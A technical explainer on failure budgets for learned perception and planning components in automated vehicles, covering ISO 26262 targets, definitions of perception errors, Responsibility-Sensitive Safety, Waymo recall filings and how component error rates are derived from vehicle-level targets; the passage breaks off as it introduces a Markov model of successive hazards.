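# Failure budgets for learned perception and planning components in safety-critical vehicles

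## What is a failure budget, and why do learned components not fit the usual one?

A failure budget divides a tolerable accident rate for a vehicle into tolerable failure rates and outage durations for its parts. Engineers decide how often the whole vehicle may cause harm per hour of driving, then give the brakes, power supply, computers and sensors a share each. If every part stays within its share, the vehicle stays within its total. The method suits hardware because parts rarely fail and handbooks record their failure rates. It fits self-driving vehicles less well because they rely heavily on learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, and these components make errors far more often than a vehicle may crash.

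### Perception and planning

Czarnecki's University of Waterloo slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, divide an automated driving system into sensing, perception, a world model, planning and control, and actuation. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, typically a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a pedestrian twelve metres ahead on the left, walking towards the kerb. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes low-level perception, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, from high-level perception, which recognises objects and interprets the scene. Planning uses the description to produce a path and a speed, which actuation carries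 out through the steering, motor and brakes.

Many designs put a prediction stage between perception and planning to estimate where other road users will be a few seconds later. Neural networks can fill any of these stages or merge them. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes the extreme case, an end-to-end network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and directly outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. ChauffeurNet, a system in the same survey, starts from a bird's-eye view with the objects already marked and uses a single network for both prediction and path planning. The choice affects a failure budget because an engineer can check separate stages, for example by comparing the list of pedestrians with the pedestrians who were really there. An end-to-end network need not produce such a list, so engineers may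 be able to judge only the driving itself.

### Errors, failures and outages

An error is an output that departs from the truth or from what was required, such as one missed pedestrian in one camera frame. A camera delivers many frames a second, so one miss may have no consequence. A failure is an error, or a run of errors, that leaves the component unable to do what the vehicle's safety requires at that moment. The definition in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is close to this. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for a safety-analysis tool, defines failure as the loss of the ability to perform a function "as required", and adds that performing as required is a stronger condition than performing as specified. A component can therefore meet its specification and still fail if the specification was wrong. The standard uses a third term, fault, for an abnormal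 condition that can lead to a failure, such as a cracked solder joint or a mistake in the code.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. When it is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF), so a component that fails 0.01 times an hour has an MTBF of 100 hours. An outage is the time from the start of a failure until correct service returns. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, allows for both permanent and transient failures, so an outage may be temporary. Recovery is how an outage ends. The component may correct itself, another channel (a second complete path from sensors to an output) may take over, the vehicle may stop, or a person may help.

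Failure rate and outage length together give the unavailability, the fraction of operating time that a component spends in outage. Write λ for the failure rate, counted over the hours in which the component works, and d for the mean outage in hours. On average the component works for 1/λ hours and is then out for d hours, and so on round the cycle. The fraction of time lost is d divided by the whole cycle, 1/λ + d, which simplifies to

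U = λd / (1 + λd)

If a component has one outage an hour, lasting one second, λd is 1/3,600, or about 0.000278. Dividing by the denominator, 1.000278, hardly changes this, so the component is unavailable about 0.028% of the time. The denominator matters only when a component is out of service for a large share of the time.

A component that fails for one second every hour has the same unavailability as one that fails once in 3,600 hours and stays out for an hour, but the effect on the vehicle is very different. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, the vehicle travels 30 metres without the first component during each outage. It would travel over 100 kilometres without the second if it kept driving at that speed.

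### An ordinary budget

Suppose a manufacturer allows hardware failures to leave a vehicle unable to stop safely at most 100 times per billion hours of driving. The numbers in the split below are invented.

| Part | Allowed dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Brakes | 25 |
| Power supply | 15 |
| Computers | 35 |
| Sensors | 25 |
| Whole vehicle | 100 |

The shares add up because in this design the failure of any one part is enough to cause the loss, and failures are so rare that two almost never happen at once. Suppose the best available computer can get no lower than 50. The engineers can take 15 from the other parts' shares, if the makers of those parts can meet the tighter limits. They can also fit a second computer, or add a check that catches some of the computer's failures and stops the vehicle before they do harm. Engineers usually track the budget with a fault tree,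 a diagram that starts from the accident to be prevented and works down through the combinations of part failures that could cause it.

Engineers quote such small rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. ISO 26262 attaches a target in this unit to each safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the steering shall not turn without a command". The target depends on the goal's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that the level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. A goal is rated ASIL D only when it falls in the worst class on all three scales.

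The target for ASIL D is fewer than 10 FIT, or less than one hazardous hardware failure in 100 million hours. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) lists this target along with 100 FIT for levels C and B (only a recommendation at B) and no target for A. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same values. Both predate the second edition of ISO 26262 (December 2018), which expresses the quantity as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). The In Compliance Magazine article takes 9,500 hours as a typical useful life for a car. Over that life, a rate of 10 FIT means that about one vehicle in 10,500 violates the safety goal in question through a hardware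 failure.

An ASIL D budget of 10 FIT is small once it is divided among all the hardware behind a safety goal. In the control-design paper's example, a ready-made control unit uses 3 FIT, leaving 7 for everything else. *In Compliance Magazine* describes an electric power-steering system in which the chip that drives the motor fails at an estimated 28 FIT in a way that could turn the wheels without a command. That is nearly three times the whole ASIL D budget, so the design includes a check that compares the measured motor current with what is plausible and cuts the power if the two disagree. The check catches an estimated 90 percent of these failures, leaving 2.8 FIT uncovered. The other 25.2 FIT do harm only if the check has already broken, which is a much rarer combination.

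### Random and systematic failures

All of these figures concern hardware. ISO 26262 separates two kinds of failure and assigns numbers to only one, random hardware failure. Such a failure can occur unpredictably during a part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but among a million relays the proportion that stick in a year is fairly stable. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring in-vehicle networks, reproduces the textbook "bathtub curve" for such parts, in which the failure rate starts high because of manufacturing defects, stays flat for a long period, then rises as the parts wear out. A budget with one constant rate per part describes the flat period.

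A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", according to the standard quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, documentation or the like can remove it. Some hardware failures and all software failures are systematic. Software doesn't wear out, but a program that divides by zero whenever the speed reads exactly 88 will do so every time, in every car that runs it.

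The standard addresses such failures through the development process. ISO (2018) explains in the accompanying guidelines that an ASIL is primarily about achieving systematic safety, and that the probabilistic targets concern only random hardware failures. For software, a higher level requires more rigorous specification, design, review and testing. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) shows how tables in Part 6 of the standard rate each method for each level. Among the error-handling mechanisms, for example, graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced service) is highly recommended at ASIL C, and ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy. This process does not produce a failure rate for the software, and the budget treats the rate as zero.

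Civil aviation has the same arrangement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that in conventional aircraft systems only hardware receives a share of the quantitative safety objective, and that software guidelines intentionally avoid the idea of a failure probability.

### Why a trained network fits neither treatment

According to Pai, a trained network that no longer learns in use is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it is given that image. Its failures are therefore systematic by the standard's definition. Some networks are not deterministic, such as those using Monte Carlo dropout, a technique Cheng and colleagues describe that switches off neurons at random during operation.

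The vehicle, however, practically never meets the same image twice. Sun, rain, clothing, parked cars and the angle of the road combine differently each time, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations the network gets wrong. Its failures therefore arrive at unpredictable moments, much as a relay's do, although the chance lies in the road and not in the network. Pai turns this into a definition. Give every possible input x a mark of 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, multiply the mark by the probability Pr(x) that the input occurs, and add up:

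probability of failure = Σ mark(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pai counts every wrong response as a failure, so in the vocabulary above this is a probability of error per input. That probability depends on where the vehicle drives, as an example with invented numbers shows. A network gets only two kinds of image wrong, and it always gets them wrong. Pedestrians against a low sun make up 1 image in 10,000, and pedestrians through a wet windscreen at night make up 1 in 50,000, so the probability of error is 1.2 in 10,000. If the vehicle moves to a rainier city, where the second kind makes up 1 image in 1,000, the probability rises to 11 in 10,000, even though the network's weights are the same. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that, for software in general, two users of an identical program can have quite different chances of meeting a failure.

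None of this is specific to neural networks. An engineer interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that many experts used to reject probability models for software because software fails deterministically. He or she answers that there are so many possible inputs that failures can be treated as a random process. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) shows mathematically that if a program contains many faults and random inputs trigger each one only rarely, the combined failures approach a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant average rate. A log of these software failures would then look just like a log from the flat part of the bathtub curve.

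Some safety engineers still object to setting failure budgets for learned components. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and also unhelpful because it does not uncover the design problems behind the failures. The second objection is fair, since a failure rate of one in 200 hours does not show anyone what to repair. The first is weaker against a definition like Pai's, which treats only the inputs as random. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) accept that learned components fail systematically but still argue for a numerical target. They point out that some systematic faults survive any process and contribute to the vehicle's overall failure rate whether or not the budget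 accounts for them. Surviving faults are likely in learned components, and methods exist to estimate how often operation will trigger them.

Including a learned component's failure rate in the budget seems right, because leaving it out assumes that the component never fails. That assumption is at least a defensible approximation for conventional software after years of review and testing, but it is plainly false for a network. Pai's worked example is a network that looks for No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft, and the requirement he derives lets it miss the sign in one image out of ten. The design tolerates this because it combines twelve images before it confirms a sign. But a part with that error rate clearly needs a line in the budget, and Pai includes it in the same fault tree as the hardware, noting that this departs from conventional practice.

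It is hard to assign a failure rate to a neural network because it does not fail like a worn part. The Poisson argument assumes that failures are rare and independent, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will quite likely miss the same pedestrian in the next, and errors come in bursts. A handbook can list a failure rate for a relay because relays of one type are alike and stay that way. A network's rate applies only to one version of the software on one set of roads, and Zhao warns that a change to the software, the hardware or the environment can invalidate the claim. ISO 26262 offers little help because its guidelines exclude nominal performance. A network that misses a pedestrian even though its hardware is intact and its code is correct has a performance problem, which is why newer standards address learned components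 separately.

A hardware budget can usually use one number per part, the failure rate, because how long a failure lasts and how it ends are known in advance. A burnt-out driver chip, for example, stays burnt out until a workshop replaces it. A learned component's failures vary in both respects. A detector that loses a pedestrian may find her again a fifth of a second later, or may keep missing her for as long as the sun stays low behind her. The budget for a learned component therefore needs to cover how often it fails, how long each failure lasts, and how each failure ends. How a failure ends can matter as much as its frequency or duration. If the detector corrects itself after a second, the trip continues as before, but if the vehicle responds to the same one-second failure by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway, it creates a new hazard that may last until somebody moves the vehicle.

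## What counts as a failure of a perception or planning component?

A component's failure rate depends on what its engineers count as a failure. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. The network misses about one object in ten (a recall of about 90%), so if every miss counted as a failure, it would be failing almost all the time. The researchers found only three misses that could have led to severe injury, or about two per hour.

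### Wrong frames

The broadest definition of failure counts every frame in which the component's output differs from the ground truth, the correct answer for that frame. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calls this a misperception. Taken literally, the definition includes a box one pixel too wide around a pedestrian, so developers allow some tolerance. *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini and colleagues) describes the usual measure, intersection over union, which is the area shared by the network's box and the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size but a quarter of its width too far left scores 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. It counts as a detection if the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, but as an error if the threshold is 0.7.

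Developers usually report recall, the share of real objects the network finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Si and colleagues associate poor recall with collisions and poor precision with needless braking. But both scores count a pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one directly in front of the vehicle.

A narrower definition counts only errors on objects that matter to safety. Si and colleagues give priority to pedestrians ahead of the vehicle and sort them by distance. They put the braking distance at 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h, and propose separate scores for pedestrians 10 to 20 metres away and 30 to 50 metres away. Salay and colleagues give the example of counting only missed objects within 20 metres. A frame with nothing within 20 metres cannot contain such an error, so testing on empty roads will lower an error rate taken over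 all frames. Distance is a crude guide to which objects matter. A motorcycle 60 metres away can be critical to a vehicle about to turn across its path, and a pedestrian 15 metres away behind a barrier may be irrelevant.

### Errors that change the driving decision

Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. For example, falsely detecting a car in the next lane is not safety-relevant if it doesn't change that decision.

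In this scheme, Type I errors overstate the danger. The network reports an object that does not exist, or reports the car in front as nearer or slower than it is. Type II errors understate the danger. The network misses an object, or reports one as farther away or faster than it is.

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second needs 75 metres to be sure of stopping behind a stationary car. If the car is 60 metres away and the network reports 70, the vehicle brakes anyway and the error changes nothing. If the car is 70 metres away and the network reports 80, the vehicle carries on when it should brake. Both errors are ten metres, but only the one at 70 metres is safety-relevant. Oboril and colleagues write the condition for a relevant Type II error as

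reported distance > required distance > real distance

and treat the reported distance as infinite when the network misses the object altogether. One consequence is that the count no longer belongs to the network alone. Put the same network in a vehicle that keeps longer distances, and different errors become relevant.

The motorway calculation excludes Type I errors (false alarms). In its data on German motorways, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused sustained emergency braking. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind was following at less than 20 metres. Excluding false alarms is reasonable for those roads, but it may not be in traffic where drivers follow more closely.

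Oboril and colleagues' strictest grade is the severe error, a safety-relevant error that can cause a collision in one of the two highest severity classes of ISO 26262, S2 and S3, which cover severe and fatal injuries. As a rough guide, they assign a collision to these classes when the speeds of the two road users differ by more than 30 km/h. The recordings lacked detailed speeds for the other vehicles, so they graded the three PointPillars misses as severe on the worst-case assumption that each missed vehicle was stationary and their own was travelling at the speed limit. Some of the three may therefore have been harmless. The misses lasted 17 frames in total, and the researchers count each frame as a separate error, which gives about twelve errors an hour. Counting each miss once gives two an hour.

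Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, sets a stricter test in its published safety methodology. It defines a perception error as one that "inevitably leads to a crash". If the network misses a stationary car for half a second and then finds it in time to brake, Mobileye would not count an error, although Oboril and colleagues might count a severe one. Mobileye's definition suits a budget because each failure is already a crash and needs no conversion. But "inevitably" makes the definition hard to apply, because people must agree on whether the network would have recovered in time and whether the other driver could have swerved. Mobileye argues that perception is easy to score because two people will agree on whether there is a car in front, which is true but covers only part of what they would have to judge.

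### Errors over several frames

A single missed frame rarely causes a crash, so Salay and colleagues define danger over a sequence of frames. Their hazardous misperception pattern combines a driving scenario in which a particular wrong move by the vehicle leads to a crash with the set of misperception sequences that would cause that move. In their main example, the vehicle is waiting to turn left at an intersection while another car approaches. If the network misses the approaching car for several frames, or gets its position or speed wrong, the planner may treat the road as clear and begin the turn. Fewer misses can be enough when the approaching car is faster.

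Engineers can still test the network frame by frame, but they draw the test frames from the scenario in question and count only the errors that belong to the pattern. How they convert the frame count into a pattern count depends on why the errors occur. Suppose, for illustration, that the network misplaces the approaching car in one frame out of ten, and that three misplacements in a row set off the turn. If rain causes the errors and they are independent from frame to frame, all three frames in a given run are wrong once in 1,000 times. If the cause is reflective paint, which one car in ten has, the network misplaces that car in every frame, so one approach in ten sets off the turn even though the overall share of wrong frames is the same. Salay and colleagues use rain and reflective surfaces to make the same distinction.

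Of the definitions so far, this one suits a failure budget best. It requires a great deal of analysis, because engineers have to list the dangerous scenarios beforehand. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Most of those crashes happened with human drivers at the wheel, however, and a network may cause other kinds of crashes.

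### Why planning is harder to score

All these definitions compare an output with a ground truth. Mobileye points out that planning usually has none. Two people may disagree on whether a vehicle should yield at an intersection or take its right of way, and people often judge the decision only in hindsight, after an accident. The safest decision is also not always the best one. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest vehicle would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out between them. No human drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk to keep traffic moving. Recordings are also less useful for planning than for perception, because a planner that had acted differently would have changed what the other drivers did next.

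In some situations the law determines what counts as a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. This is clearly an error under traffic law. Mobileye accepts that speed limits and similar rules settle part of the question, but notes that the law also contains vague instructions, such as to drive according to road conditions.

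### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's answer is to write the missing rules down as mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turn it into five rules:

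1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the rule on hitting someone from behind, they calculate the gap that a vehicle needs if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. The rear vehicle takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates during that time. Then it brakes. The required gap is the distance the rear vehicle covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers before it stops:

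d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time, a is the maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the guaranteed braking of the rear vehicle, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front vehicle. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

In their motorway examples, Oboril and colleagues use a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s². If both vehicles have those values and travel at 30 metres a second, the four terms are 15, 0.25, 60.06 and 56.25 metres. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a required gap of about 19 metres. Different braking assumptions change this gap considerably.

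| Hardest braking of front car (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking of rear vehicle (m/s²) | Required gap at 30 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 30.3 |
| 8 | 6 | 39.1 |
| Front car already stationary | 8 | 75.3 |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the required distance, and the rear vehicle must then make a proper response. It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, must then brake by at least b_r, and may not set off again from a standstill until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle which always responds this way never hits the car in front. The gap must become unsafe before any crash, and they chose the required distance so that a proper response from that moment prevents the crash. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies.

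Under RSS, a planner fails when it does not make the proper response to a dangerous situation, and an engineer can check whether it did. Mobileye aims for zero such failures, which it expresses as an MTBF of infinity.

That zero is valid only while the assumptions hold. Suppose the vehicle follows at 19.1 metres and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the expected 8. The front car stops after 45 metres, which leaves the rear vehicle 64.1 metres to stop. It needs at least 71, even if it does not accelerate during the response time, so it hits the car in front without breaking a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in this case. A very high value for b_f would avoid the problem, but the vehicle would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. The researchers want regulators to set the values,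 with different ones for wet or icy roads. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, includes safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on, but a theorem cannot establish how hard another car will actually brake. A budget that allots zero failures to planning therefore needs a separate entry for crashes in which another road user violates the assumptions.

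RSS also presupposes correct perception. If a car is half as far away as perception reports, a planner can keep the required gap to the reported position and still be too close. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, write that RSS can ensure safe operation if perception is error-free, and on that basis they leave planning errors out of their model. The model therefore assigns all the remaining risk to perception. That seems to understate the risk from planning, since the school-bus error had nothing to do with following distances.

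### When there is no interface to score

Si and colleagues cite NVIDIA's argument for end-to-end networks, that hand-designed interfaces between stages limit performance by restricting the flow of information. But they confine their own reliability measure to systems with separate stages, because measurable performance criteria are much harder to formulate for end-to-end networks.

Some of the definitions above cannot be applied to a network that outputs only driving commands. Without a reported distance, nobody can check whether it was greater than the required one, and without a list of objects, nobody can count misses within 20 metres or look for a run of them before a left turn. Engineers can train the network to produce an object list alongside its commands, but a correct list does not prove that the steering depends on it. They can still check the vehicle's motion against RSS if a separate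 perception channel supplies the distances. Otherwise they can score only the driving, which has no agreed right answer, so a problem that was limited to planning now affects the whole system.

### Which component failed on the flooded road?

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Salado Creek swept the car away, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

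Waymo's account suggests that planning failed, because perception detected the water and the vehicle drove in anyway. *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road*, the headline of WFTV's report (2026), describes a perception failure instead, but the filing does not support it. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt. If the network detected water but underestimated its depth, that was a Type II error, and the planner may have responded correctly to the input it received. The filing gives no depth estimate, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Waymo's engineers may also have specified slowing down as the response to suspected flooding. In that case the specification was wrong, though the planner still failed.

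The collision-based definitions fit this case badly. Oboril and colleagues require a severe error to be able to cause a collision, and a car swept away by a creek has arguably not collided with anything. The RSS formula does not help either, since it concerns gaps between vehicles. A budget for a real vehicle needs a broader definition of harm, such as the loss of vehicle control that Waymo identifies as the risk in its filing.

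Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from places where fast roads might flood, without repairing either component. In May, with these restrictions in force, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) quotes a passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, who said her Waymo drove into a flooded road at normal speed. That looks more like a perception failure than the San Antonio case does, but a passenger can't easily tell whether the car failed to detect the water or detected it and judged it shallow.

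Waymo did not always separate perception failures from planning failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. In it, Waymo attributes six incidents in Phoenix to vehicles that did not recognise ramp closure signs. It attributes seven more, all on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, to vehicles wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so an outsider cannot assign those seven to perception or to planning. Waymo's June software update addressed both, improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority. Between 1 October and 9 November its vehicles were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Waymo took its fleet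 off motorways.

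## How is the allowed error rate of a component derived from a target for the whole vehicle?

Engineers choose a tolerable crash rate for the whole vehicle, estimate the probability that a component failure leads to a crash, and divide the crash rate by that probability to get the component's allowed failure rate. If one failure in five leads to a crash, the component may fail five times as often as the vehicle may crash.

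### The target for the vehicle

Most targets start from the accident rate of human drivers. Oboril and colleagues use 2019 data from German motorways, with 19,980 accidents that they count as severe or fatal over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that distance takes 2.5 billion hours, so drivers had one such accident about every 130,000 hours. They want an automated vehicle to do 10 to 100 times better, so they set its target mean time between failures (MTBF) at one million to ten million hours. If some of these accidents caused only slight injuries, human drivers have fewer severe ones, and the target should be stricter.

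The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote in the EUR-Lex text gives the example of "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour of operation", or one death in ten million hours. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The quoted wording is from the 2022 version; the European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, including its annex on compliance assessment.

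The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data. It adds that these data do not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform or what current technology can do, which manufacturers should also consider under the regulation where information exists. An average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a vehicle that only matches it may drive worse than a careful person.

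*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives US rates of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is one reported crash every 16,000 hours and one death every 2.5 million hours. The European figure would then be about four times stricter than the American average.

Engineers have to convert a limit on deaths before comparing it with a limit on severe accidents. If one severe accident in 20 killed someone, a limit of one death in ten million hours would allow one severe accident in 500,000 hours. The choice of harm and the conversion between harms can change the budget as much as any property of the network.

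A usable error budget for a component has to include the probability that an error leads to a crash, because most misclassified images do no harm. Applying the vehicle's limit directly to the component gives a hopelessly strict target. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a limit of one failure in 100 million driving hours for road vehicles, and argues that a classifier that gets one image in 100 million wrong is unusable in a car limited to one failure in a billion images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every misclassified image counted as a vehicle failure, the hourly limit would allow only one in 3.6 trillion.

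### From crashes to perception errors

Oboril and colleagues estimate that probability from traffic data. In their model a crash needs a perception error and a dangerous traffic situation at the same time, and they treat the two as independent. The vehicle's failure rate is then the perception error rate multiplied by the probability of being in a dangerous situation. Both can change with speed, so the researchers divide driving into speed bands and add up the results:

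λ = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ · sᵢ

Here λ is the vehicle's failure rate, pᵢ is the share of time spent in speed band i, eᵢ is the perception error rate in that band, and sᵢ is the probability of a dangerous situation there.

The model is applied to cars following other cars on motorways, using traffic data from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counts as dangerous if the car in front is braking, or if the vehicle is closing on it and would hit it within five seconds. In the middle speed band, a car spends 2.1% of its time behind a braking car, 0.3% behind a slower car that is accelerating, and 15.2% behind a slower car at constant speed, for a total of 17.6%.

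| Speed (km/h) | Share of time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

If the perception error rate is the same in every speed band, the formula reduces to λ = 0.199 · e, so about one severe miss in five leads to a crash. Oboril and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a vehicle should never drive so fast that its required distance exceeds the range of its sensors.

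To get the requirement for the network, they divide the vehicle's target by 0.199.

| Target: hours between severe crashes | Allowed severe misses per million hours | Hours between severe misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.5 | 2,000,000 |

The paper contains some errors that matter to anyone who reuses it. One passage gives the combined factor as 0.176, which is the value for the middle band alone, although the requirements are derived from 0.199. The text also gives both 100 and 10 misses per million hours as the limit for matching or beating human drivers, while the formula gives 39 for an MTBF of 130,000 hours. Finally, the paper names the slowest band as the main contributor to the risk. Dangerous situations are most frequent in that band, but the middle band contributes more because cars spend much more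 time in it.

The factor of 0.199 is uncertain. Oboril and colleagues found that each recording they added shifted the speed distribution considerably, so HighD does not represent German motorway driving well enough. HighD also records human drivers, and an automated vehicle that keeps longer gaps would meet fewer dangerous situations, so its network could be allowed more errors.

### Testing a real detector against the requirement

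The same model can also convert a measured error rate into a vehicle MTBF. Oboril and colleagues counted 12.1 wrong frames an hour for PointPillars (the paper prints "errors/second"). Multiplying this rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 vehicle failures an hour, or an MTBF of about 0.4 hours, compared with 130,000 hours for a human driver on the motorway.

Oboril and colleagues chose PointPillars, an academic detector, to illustrate the method. They expect a real vehicle with several cameras, lidars and radars to do much better. They had no large public set of perception data from motorways, so they took the misses from the Lyft dataset and the traffic situations from HighD.

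Counting each miss once gives the vehicle an MTBF of 2.3 hours, but this estimate rests on only three misses. For a Poisson process, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of misses in the same period is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the MTBF between about 0.8 and 11 hours. The detector is at least ten thousand times worse than a human driver anywhere in that range, so the uncertainty does not change the conclusion, though it would for a detector close to its target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) asks engineers to quantify the uncertainty of each estimated failure rate, because estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a lot of data and data are usually scarce.

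Counting wrong frames also makes the calculated MTBF depend on the sensor's frame rate. The recordings contain five frames a second, so the 17 frames with misses lasted 3.4 seconds. At 20 frames a second, the same misses would have produced 68 wrong frames and reduced the calculated MTBF to a quarter, although the vehicle would have been no less safe. Oboril and colleagues plan to take duration into account in later work.

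The calculation may also adjust for danger twice. A miss counts as safety-relevant only if the vehicle is already too close to the object, which is a dangerous situation, and multiplying by 0.199 reduces the rate again for much the same reason. The overlap is smaller in this test because the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary, and the factor partly offsets that pessimistic assumption. With the true speeds, an engineer should either count all misses and apply the factor, or count only the safety-relevant misses without it.

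Error rates from the literature need similar care before they go into such a model. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, looked for published figures and found weak sources. An earlier list took its radar failure probability from a 1954 publication and its lidar and camera values from a source that called them arbitrary.

Richter and colleagues' own figure for a pedestrian detector is also wrong. The detector, which combines lidar and camera, was right in 99.16% of 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of recording. They treat 99.16% as the probability of getting through 267 seconds without a failure, and obtain 0.114 failures an hour. But the detector was wrong in the other 0.84% of frames, which is about 67 wrong frames in 267 seconds, or some 900 an hour. Even if all 67 came in a single burst, that would be one failure in 267 seconds,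 or 13 an hour. A budget that used 0.114 would therefore understate the failure rate by a factor of at least a hundred.

### Hazards one after another

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) adds a case missing from Oboril's model, in which the vehicle detects a danger but responds badly. It uses a Markov model, in which a system moves between a few states and the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

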